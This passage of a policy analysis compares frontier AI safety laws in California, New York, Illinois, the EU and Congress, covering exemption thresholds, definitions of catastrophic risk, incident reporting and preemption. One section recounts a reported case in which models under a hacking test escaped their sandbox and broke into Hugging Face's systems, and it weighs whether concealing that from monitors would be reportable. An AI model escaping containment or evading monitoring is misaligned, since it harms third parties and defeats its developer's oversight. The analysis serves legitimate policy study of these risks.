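Companies also responded to large privileges but not to small ones. From 2007, companies with floats below $700 million had 15 extra days to file their reports, but Ewens and colleagues found no clustering below that line until 2012, when the JOBS Act introduced much more valuable privileges. Few firms are likely to avoid crossing a line if the duties above it are light, as they are for a developer that writes itself a modest framework.

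### Fifty employees and $10 billion in assets

The most discouraging evidence about thresholds comes from France, where firms with at least 50 employees have had to run a works council, share profits with staff and draw up a formal plan before larger redundancies, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusual number with just under 50 employees. They estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the country at 3.4% of GDP in their main model, but only 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

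Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms there also responded less to new demand for their products, presumably because meeting it would have meant hiring a fiftieth employee. They estimated from their model that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. The loss was confined to minor improvements, however, because a firm with a breakthrough expects to grow far beyond 50 employees and so has little reason to stop at 49.

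That exception matters for frontier AI because a serious challenger is usually relying on a breakthrough. The French duties also differ from a safety framework because much of their cost grows with the workforce, so it does not become a lighter burden relative to a firm's size as the firm grows. Still, the French results show that a badly placed threshold can reduce innovation among the firms it exempts, which a count of surviving small firms would not show.

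American banks offer a closer parallel to an abrupt loss of revenue. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 caps the fees a bank can charge shops for debit card payments once the bank and its affiliates reach $10 billion in assets. The cap roughly halved the average fee for the banks it covered. The federal consumer finance regulator also supervises banks above the threshold, and until 2018 they had to run yearly stress tests. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) compared banks near the threshold and found that those just below it slowed their growth.

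The bank rules can also encourage mergers. Suppose a bank with $9.9 billion in assets earns $20 million a year from debit cards and would lose half of that once its assets passed $10 billion. If it earns 1% a year on its assets, it needs about $1 billion more to replace the lost $10 million. Buying another bank could add that all at once, whereas growing slowly would leave it worse off for years. A bank that doesn't want to buy may prefer to sell to a larger one that already complies.

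### Could a developer stay below $500 million?

It would be harder for an AI developer to hold down its revenue than it is for a public company to hold down its float. A company can reduce its float by buying back shares, but to reduce its revenue it generally has to turn away customers or charge them less. This is partly why Ewens and colleagues concentrated on float, even though the emerging growth rules also had a revenue limit.

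A developer close to the revenue threshold in December could delay a large contract until January, but this would postpone the duties by at most a year and increase the next year's revenue. Moving sales to a subsidiary would not help, because the state laws count affiliates. A developer that sells through an independent cloud company may have a better option, because its accounts might show only its share of the customer's payment as revenue, rather than the whole payment, depending on the contract. Regulators would then have to decide whether to accept the lower figure.

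Few developers would gain by holding back their growth. With the light programme, which costs $1.4 million a year, the unprofitable range ends at $507 million. The heavy programme's range is wider, and a firm growing by 20% a year would need a year to cross it, while one growing by 5% a year would need almost four. The motive to hold back is therefore strongest for a slow-growing firm with a settled business, which is unlikely to displace OpenAI.

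Investors would also object to a developer limiting its sales to stay exempt. If they value it at ten times its revenue, turning away $50 million of sales reduces its value by $500 million, while paying $20 million a year forever, discounted at 10%, costs the equivalent of $200 million today. Ewens made a similar point about public companies, telling Columbia Business School that their ultimate goal is to grow and that "you’re going to cross that threshold eventually."

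Selling the company to an incumbent is a more plausible response. Bradford gives the example of five small firms that would each spend 100 to comply. If they merged, compliance would cost 350 in total, so a merger that costs 50 would save them 100 overall. He adds that the cost of a merger should include any loss of competition. A developer's founders have no reason to count that loss, because the incumbent's customers bear most of it.

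An incumbent with a compliance programme could add the developer's models to it for much less than the developer would spend alone. The buyer would save at most the full $20 million a year, worth $200 million at the same discount rate. A developer valued at ten times its $500 million revenue is worth $5 billion, so the saving could raise the price a buyer would offer by up to 4%. With the light programme, the figure is about 0.3%. That probably wouldn't persuade founders who expected to win the market, but it might persuade a company already considering a sale because it couldn't get enough chips. The incentive is also strongest just before the exemption ends, when the developer is most likely to have become a real competitor.

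### Which features made exemptions effective?

A clear size threshold helps everyone, but how regulators measure size matters almost as much as where they set the threshold. The SEC checked float on one day a year, so managers had a reason to depress the share price just before that day. A full year's revenue, which the state AI laws use, is harder to manipulate. The federal AI bill's 36-month totals would be harder still, though regulators would also take longer to recognise that a firm had shrunk.

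Giving firms time to adapt was probably the most useful feature for challengers. The JOBS Act gave companies up to five years of lighter duties, and under a French reform that took effect in 2020, many duties begin only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five consecutive years. Five years would be too long for a developer with a dangerous model, but one year would be enough to write a framework and find an auditor. California allows no general grace period, so adding one is the most obvious improvement its legislators could make.

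The rule for regaining an exemption needs similar care. Under the early Sarbanes-Oxley rules, a company that grew to $75 million had to shrink below $25 million to regain its exemption, which made crossing the threshold a much bigger decision. Growing is less risky under the state AI laws, which count only the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer whose revenue falls below $500 million is free of the heavier duties the following year.

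Inflation gradually narrows a small-firm exemption if its dollar limit is fixed. The government adjusts the revenue limit for emerging growth companies every five years, and it has risen from $1 billion to $1.235 billion. The $75 million float limit did not change between 2002 and 2025, although inflation cut its real value by more than 40%. Its critics had to go back to Congress, and *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) lists a draft bill that would order the SEC to revise its thresholds. Automatic adjustment would have made at least part of that campaign unnecessary.

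In 2020 the SEC added a second test, which freed companies with revenue below $100 million from the auditor's report even if their float was as high as $700 million. It was thinking of firms such as biotechnology companies, which investors may value highly years before they have anything to sell. An AI laboratory with rich investors and no customers is in the same position, and the state laws already exempt it. But the SEC's choice is weaker support for exempting the laboratory, because an unsafe model could harm anyone, whereas most of the loss from a biotechnology company's faulty accounts falls on its investors.

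Counting affiliates prevents a large company from splitting into small ones to collect exemptions, but only if the definition of an affiliate is firm. Dharmapala describes research showing that companies facing high audit costs classified more of their shareholders as affiliates, because affiliates' shares don't count towards float. AI developers would instead have an incentive to argue that a rich investor does not control them. The state laws don't specify what percentage of ownership counts as control, so the first developer with a dominant investor and modest revenue may test the definition in court.

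## Do the laws fix the leading firms' idea of risk?

An exemption can spare a small developer the cost of a safety framework, but it doesn't change which dangers a framework has to cover. The critics' second charge is that the leading companies focused on a few sudden and very large harms, and legislators then made that choice official. The legal texts partly support this. Their categories of harm are largely the companies' own, but the American laws apply to much smaller disasters than the companies had in mind. The European code also adds a danger that none of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered when the Commission published the code.

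### What counts as catastrophic

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
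2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

New York's final law repeats this almost word for word, partly because of the governor. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the legislature's text or replace all of it with California's, and the compromise replaced much of it with California's. The Illinois General Assembly used the same figures and three kinds of conduct in SB 315.

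The federal definition in Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) is also very similar, but it adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the first item. This closes a gap in the state definitions, which cover a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. They might not apply if a criminal gang used a model to write software that shuts down a regional power grid but directed the attack itself.

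The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the European market, because of either the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The code of practice requires every signatory to assess four risks, three of which match the American list. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

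### The companies' categories

The table compares these texts with the three companies' frameworks as they stood when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. "Threshold" means the company had defined a level of ability that would trigger safeguards.

| Danger | American laws and federal bill | EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
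| Cyberattack | Yes, with the limits described above | Yes | Under study | Threshold | Threshold |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through AI research | Under study | Exploratory |
| AI that automates AI research | Not listed | Not a separate risk | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | Dropped in April 2025 | Threshold, new that month |
| Discrimination, job losses, concentration of power | No | Only if the provider identifies a systemic risk | No | No | No |

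The obvious overlap in the first three rows is the critics' best evidence. But legislators did not copy the frameworks in full. All three companies had a threshold for models that could automate AI research, which no American definition mentions. The companies feared that such automation might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to manage it.

The American laws also set a much lower threshold for severity. Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the harms they covered. A release of nerve gas that killed 60 people would fall far short of those examples, but it would count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

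The companies' idea of risk can also change, as it did with manipulation. OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, but the company removed it in April 2025 and left persuasion to its usage rules. In July, the Commission made manipulation a risk that signatories to the European code must address, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in September. The timing suggests that the code influenced Google DeepMind, though the company may have been planning the change anyway.

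### What the American definition leaves out

A harm can fall outside SB 53 because of its size, its cause or the way it accumulates. Suppose employers across the country use a model to screen job applicants, and it rejects 200,000 people because of their race. Nobody dies, the applicants lose wages rather than property, and the model hasn't done any of the three things the law lists, so the developer's framework doesn't have to mention the problem.

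The words "single incident" exclude many other large harms. If a model helped a thousand separate fraudsters steal $2 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no one fraud would come near the threshold. Nor would the definition cover a chatbot that worsened the mental health of millions of teenagers, or a model that let firms dismiss a million office workers. Even a very large financial shock might not count, because under SB 53 a fall in the value of shares is not property damage.

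Concentration of power fits the legal definition less clearly. A group that used AI agents to seize control of a government would probably commit several of the listed crimes in doing so. But a government that used AI for lawful mass surveillance, or a company that came to dominate the economy by legal means, would not count as a catastrophic risk under the laws. The exclusion for lawful federal activity also puts any lawful concentration of power by the federal government outside the definition.

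A short list of risks is easier to test and enforce. A developer can design a test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent much more easily than a test of whether it damages democracy, and a regulator can tell whether the developer ran the first test. Covering every serious harm would also make the framework longer and more expensive, which would hurt entrants most. So critics who want a broader idea of risk and critics who want lower compliance costs are asking for opposite changes to the law.

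### The European dispute over fundamental rights

This argument arose while Europe's code was being drafted. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, signatories had to assess only the four risks that are in the final code, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks they could consider.

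Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and that a voluntary code should not narrow what Parliament and the member states had agreed. Civil society groups also objected that companies seldom spend money on optional assessments. A bias in one large model can also spread to thousands of products whose makers can't inspect or retrain the model. Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the code to protect access to reliable information, left the process.

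The drafters' case for the shorter list was mainly legal. The Act covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models discriminate too. Whether a model discriminates also depends heavily on its use, and the Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring.

That argument is fairly strong for ordinary bias in hiring. It is weaker for harms that grow with a model's abilities, such as cheap automated surveillance of a whole population, which was not possible with older models. The objectors also had a point about incentives, since lists are made compulsory because companies might not otherwise look for the harms on them.

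The final code partly addressed the objections. Signatories must follow a process to identify further systemic risks, and must consider fundamental rights and examples such as discrimination, privacy and concentration of power. A provider that decides none of these is systemic for its model doesn't have to assess them further, but it must explain to the AI Office how it identified the risks. The provider therefore makes the first judgement about every risk except the four that the code names.

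### How a definition could become fixed

Defining risk in a statute is only the first stage in settling what counts as risk. For example, a leading developer might measure a model's biological weapons risk with an exam of 200 laboratory questions, and promise in its framework to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. That exam could become the standard for all developers without any legislature voting for it.

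SB 53 gives the exam a legal role because it requires a framework to describe thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the exam supplies one. Other states then adopt the same wording. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it.

Next, under the Illinois law, an auditor will check whether the developer gave the exam and acted on the result as promised, but not whether 200 written questions are a good measure of danger. After a few clean audits, the exam will have a track record that a better but newer method lacks. The auditor's staff will also have learned how to check it, and they will probably look for something similar at their next client.

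Courts could strengthen the exam's position through negligence suits. SB 53 leaves people's rights under other laws intact, so victims of a disaster could sue the developer, whose lawyers would then point out that every leading company used the same exam. SB 53 itself sets no general duty to keep risks reasonable, and only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* therefore goes too far in saying that the law turns debates about AI safety into a "duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

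This would help the developer, but American courts do not usually treat following common practice as a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radio receivers, which few tugs carried at the time. The appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new safety devices. A court could likewise hold a developer liable for relying on a poor exam, even if the rest of the industry relied on it too.

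Rivals may copy the leading firms' risk assessments even if no court ever considers them. Brookings expects investors, customers and acquirers to start treating risk assessments as normal, and says start-ups may adopt them voluntarily. SB 53 requires large developers to address "industry-consensus best practices" in their frameworks. The more firms use these assessments, the more they look like one of those practices, so the law ends up covering a practice it helped to spread.

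Only the first of these stages has clearly happened. The audits in Illinois have not begun, and no court seems to have judged a developer by its rivals' frameworks. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk may be the most durable part, because California reviews its definition of a frontier developer every year but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Did the companies choose these risks?

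Defenders of the laws reply that biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control worry many people who don't work for AI companies. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 cites the state's expert working group, which stressed growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined powerful models by much the same three dangers. It came weeks after Anthropic published its first safety policy and before OpenAI or Google DeepMind published theirs.

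CSIS attributes the similarity to overlap among the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher and a vocal supporter of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, went on to chair the European working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the European code and the California report. The same companies and many of the same campaign groups took part in both processes, and some of the groups shared philanthropic funders. The list was therefore the work of a small group that included people from outside the companies. CSIS also notes that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

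Scientific support for the three dangers does not justify leaving out the others. A New York State Senate press release supporting the RAISE Act quotes the International AI Safety Report, which was written with advice from an international panel of experts. The report's list of possible harms includes hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but it begins with "large-scale labour market impacts", which neither California nor New York included in its definition. Regulating sudden disasters first was therefore a political decision, even if scientists agree that the disasters are possible.

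A second reply is that other laws deal with other harms. This is a good answer for discrimination, since most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or decisions about consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. It is less convincing for job losses and concentration of power. Competition law can stop some mergers and abuses, but no American statute requires an AI developer to assess how its next model might affect employment.

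The reply also assumes that legislators can keep passing those other laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although BillTrack50 notes that states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. Federal law might therefore prevent a state from requiring safety frameworks to cover mass manipulation. Trahan proposed in November to let state laws stand where they are more protective, which would reduce this problem, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no bill text had followed.

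### Could a developer with a different idea of safety comply?

The third reply is that developers are free to write their own frameworks. Two hypothetical developers provide a test of this reply. Both have enough revenue for the full duties to apply to them.

The first developer builds models that answer questions but cannot take actions. Its engineers think this design prevents loss of control, so they see no point in thresholds based on a model's capabilities. In California, the developer could state in its framework that it uses no such thresholds and explain why. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill supports this reading. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and asks developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could still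 object that the framework skipped a required topic. The developer would also need a proper answer about biological weapons, because a model that only answers questions can still explain how to make one.

This developer would have more trouble in Europe. Under the code, signatories are to define levels of risk by what a model can do, at least for the four named risks, so the developer would have to run capability tests that its engineers consider irrelevant. It could try to persuade the AI Office that its method was at least as safe, or decline to sign and prove compliance in another way. Either would probably take its lawyers and engineers more time than following the template. The federal bill could cause the same difficulty if the Department of Commerce based its minimum requirements on capability thresholds.

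The second developer believes the gravest danger is a small group using AI to take power. It tests its models for hidden loyalties to particular people and limits how much computing any one customer can use. It can comply with the laws everywhere, but it gets no credit under them for this work. It must also write a framework covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so in effect it pays for two safety programmes. A competitor that ignored concentration of power would pay for only one, and its compliance documents would look just as responsible.

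The state laws would not put either developer out of business. If the second developer chose the light compliance programme costed earlier, addressing the official risks would cost it well under 1% of its revenue. The disadvantage would become serious only if regulators began prescribing methods in detail.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed why the wording of these definitions matters. OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI said that the models escaped a "sandboxed testing environment", reached the internet and exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* reports, but Hugging Face found no sign that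 they had altered its public models. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

This was an autonomous cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's controls, so it combined two of the dangers that the laws name. SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force, requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them clearly do not fit, because the models did not injure anyone by stealing or altering a frontier model's weights, the damage was far from catastrophic, and the loss of control injured nobody.

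Whether the fourth kind applies is arguable. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations are exempt only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was meant to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception might not apply. The answer would then depend on whether the models had deceived anyone. Breaking out through a technical flaw is not obviously deception, but hiding the escape from OpenAI's monitors would be.

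A California State Senate press release about the bill had listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as reportable incidents, with no mention of injury. Anyone who relied on it would have expected the breach to be reportable.

| Text | In force in July 2026 | Would OpenAI have had to report the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Only if the models deceived OpenAI |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Same question as in California |
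| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Probably the same question |
| Earlier version of New York's bill | No | Probably |
| EU code | Yes, for signatories | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No | More likely than under the state laws, as loss of control need not cause injury |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | No | Probably not |

New York nearly adopted a broader definition of a safety incident. An earlier version of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website included the "critical failure" of technical controls and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The incident had to give evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the bill made no exception for evaluations. Models that broke out of a test and attacked another company would probably have met that standard. The final law uses California's definition instead.

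SB 53 could still apply to the breach through OpenAI's safety framework. Large developers have to describe in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI had promised a particular kind of containment and failed to provide it, the state could seek a penalty.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident. Some of the bill's thresholds are far lower than California's. Unintended conduct by a model would count as an incident if it killed 10 people or caused $100 million in economic damage, and concealment from a monitoring system would count even without any injury.

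But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies all of this only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The breach began inside such a test, so the bill would probably not have covered it, even though the sponsors cited the breach to promote the bill. The sponsors did not write the exception with OpenAI in mind. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' involvement.

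The bill might also miss the breach because it covers only technology that a company offers to third parties. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, says that the test used a model OpenAI had not released. But Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If customers already had access to Sol, this limit would not exclude the whole incident.

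Some exception is reasonable, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a developer that had to tell the government every time they succeeded might test less. But the exception also reflects the companies' idea of risk, in which a developer uses evaluations to discover danger before release. In July the evaluation itself created the danger and harmed a company that had no part in it.

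A narrower exception could protect testing without excusing an escape. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the environment arguably stopped being controlled when the models reached the internet. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. Lieu and Moran could solve most of the problem by adding a condition that ends the exception as soon as a model affects anything outside the test.

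## Can the rules be revised once they are law?

Lieu and Moran could correct the testing exception in their kill switch bill by adding a few words, because Congress hasn't enacted the bill. Correcting a law already in force is harder. Somebody has to notice the problem, find a better rule and have the power to adopt it. Regulatory learning means planning from the start for officials to collect evidence while a rule is in force, compare the rule with other approaches and then amend it. This matters for entrenchment because a mistake that burdens entrants gives incumbents a lasting advantage only if nobody corrects it.

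Under SB 53, for example, developers must report a theft of model weights only if somebody is hurt. The cycle might begin with California's officials learning of several thefts that developers had no duty to report. The officials could compare SB 53's wording with the federal bill, H.R. 9925, which has no such condition, and the legislature could then delete the condition.

### Who can change what

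| Law or bill | Evidence collected | Who can change what | How often | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of internal risk assessments | Department of Technology recommends new definitions; only the legislature can adopt them | Yearly | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus ownership statements | An office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules | No fixed interval for new rules | None, as the law is not yet in effect |
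| EU AI Act and code | Frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | The Commission can change the compute threshold; the AI Office oversees revision of the code | Threshold at any time; code about every two years; whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Threshold still 10<sup>25</sup> |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, audits and verifiers' assessments | An Under Secretary of Commerce could update minimum requirements and raise thresholds | Requirements yearly; thresholds at least every two years | None, as it is only a bill |

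California's review covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Department of Technology has to consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and take advice from academics, industry and open-source developers. But the legislature can ignore the department's advice, and the review doesn't extend to the ten framework topics or to what counts as an incident. The state's Office of Emergency Services can itself let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

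New York's office could act faster because it can make rules without a new statute, though the first dispute may be over how far that power goes. The European Commission can change the compute threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. It can also designate a single model below the threshold, so it can respond to one dangerous model without imposing new duties on every small developer. It might do this after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, for instance.

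The federal bill gives its regulator the most to revise, but under the House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary could only raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, not lower them. This conflicts with the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary choose levels that cover the dangerous models, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has estimated for language models. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. Keeping such models within the law would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could set.

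The one-way rule is reassuring for entrants, since no official could extend the law to smaller firms, but relief could still come slowly. If the price of computing fell sharply just after a review, the next review might be two years away. Drafting a new rule and taking public comments might take another year, and the bill would then delay the change by at least 180 days. A developer that the law was never meant to cover could therefore spend three and a half years under it.

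### What the states took from one another

Supporters of state legislation often say that states learn from one another. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The wording of the laws shows that states do steadily borrow from one another.

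| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeats | $3 million for repeats | $1 million a day |
| Ownership statement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | Yes |
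| Theft of weights reportable without injury | No | No | No | Yes |

Illinois took the faster deadline, the higher penalty and the ownership statement from New York, and the protection for employees from California. It added only the audit, an idea that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. The federal bill then adopted an audit much like Illinois'.

The states were choosing among drafts, which is useful, but they had no results to learn from. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 less than five months after SB 53 took effect and more than seven months before New York's law was due to take effect. California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. Illinois legislators could not have known whether 15 days was too slow in practice or whether a framework without an audit had failed. Illinois also copied the injury condition on stolen weights, which a careful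 reader could have questioned without any data.

Colorado's experience was less encouraging. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, and that the privacy group EPIC thought the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. A state evidently can revise an AI law quickly, but Colorado did so under legal pressure and with no evidence of how the law worked.

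Comparing the states later will not reveal much either, because the same few companies are subject to all three states' laws and each will probably run one safety programme for all of them. Once Illinois requires an audit, its effects will appear in every state at once. States can still come up with new ideas and test them one at a time on the whole industry.

### When a company rewrites its own framework

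A law that refers to each developer's own framework can adapt without new legislation. A developer that discovers a new danger can add a test for it the next day, but it also decides what to remove from the framework.

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the original model for these laws, in 2026. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out planned improvements, and "Risk Reports" on the company's models. It also dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards weren't ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that if only one company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. But companies are most tempted to skip precautions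 in a close race, so the new policy removes the promise when it is most needed.

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks by then. If the promise to pause had been part of Anthropic's framework under that law, Anthropic would have had 30 days, until 26 March, to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. California's Attorney General could have sued if Anthropic had broken the promise while it still applied, or had made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could not have rejected the change on the grounds that Anthropic's reasons were weak.

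The law probably didn't reach even that far. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is outside the framework the state can enforce, so Anthropic could withdraw it without giving California a justification, unless the compliance framework changed too. Keeping two documents is a sensible way to manage legal risk, and any developer can do the same. But SB 53 then gives the public a right to an explanation only when a company changes promises it chose to put in its compliance framework.

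Under Europe's code, the regulator sees such changes earlier, because signatories must send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. H.R. 9925 would go further for the very largest developers. Like SB 53, it would require a public justification within 30 days of a material change, but it would also have a licensed verifier assess whether the safeguards were adequate. If new information or a changed model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. The developer would then have seven days to say what it would do, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, but doesn't itself oblige the developer to accept every recommendation.

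The freedom to revise a framework benefits entrants. SB 53 never required anyone to match Anthropic's 2023 policy, part of which Anthropic itself has since abandoned, so the law cannot freeze that policy as a condition of entry. If the leaders' practices become laxer, the "industry-consensus best practices" that other developers have to address may also become cheaper to follow. That weakens the case that the state laws lock in an expensive standard. However, it does nothing for the public, and the incumbents still have more influence than anyone else over the industry's consensus.

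### Three versions of preemption

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, determines who can keep revising the rules. Trahan and Obernolte have jointly proposed two versions of preemption, and Trahan has outlined another.

| Version | State rules displaced | Duration | State laws that would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Three years, unless Congress renewed it | General laws and rules on how people use AI |
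| H.R. 9925, as introduced in July | New substantive obligations in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date | The same, with explicit protection for laws on minors and state procurement |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November | Rules weaker than the federal ones | No end date reported | Any law more protective than the federal one |

The June draft covered much more than safety frameworks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would also have replaced the frontier laws in California and New York, and the bill that the Illinois legislature had passed the month before. *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*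 (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

The sponsors acted on some of this. They had published the June text as a draft for comment, and before introducing the FRONTIER Act they narrowed its preemption to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the bill regulates. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this change answered the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that then supported the bill. The sponsors also changed the definition of a large developer. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, describes a June threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, like the states', which the July bill replaced with its tests of revenue and spending over 36 months.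 These revisions are the clearest case of lawmakers learning, though the sponsors learned from comments on a draft, as Illinois had learned from other states' drafts.

H.R. 9925 is narrower than the June draft, but it could hinder learning about safety frameworks more because its preemption would never expire. A state with a better idea would have to persuade Congress to let it act, rather than wait three years as it would have under the June draft.

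The bill makes this worse by barring states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new" obligations on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the sponsors evidently meant it to displace existing laws. But a state could argue that an obligation already in its law isn't new. If a court agreed, California could keep SB 53 but not strengthen it, so the legislature could not remove the injury condition on stolen weights.

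If the clause does displace the existing laws, it would instead leave a gap. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably apply on enactment, but developers would have at least a year before they needed a federal framework. Until then, California could not enforce its framework duty and the federal government would have nothing to enforce in its place. Congress could easily prevent this by starting preemption and the federal framework duty on the same day.

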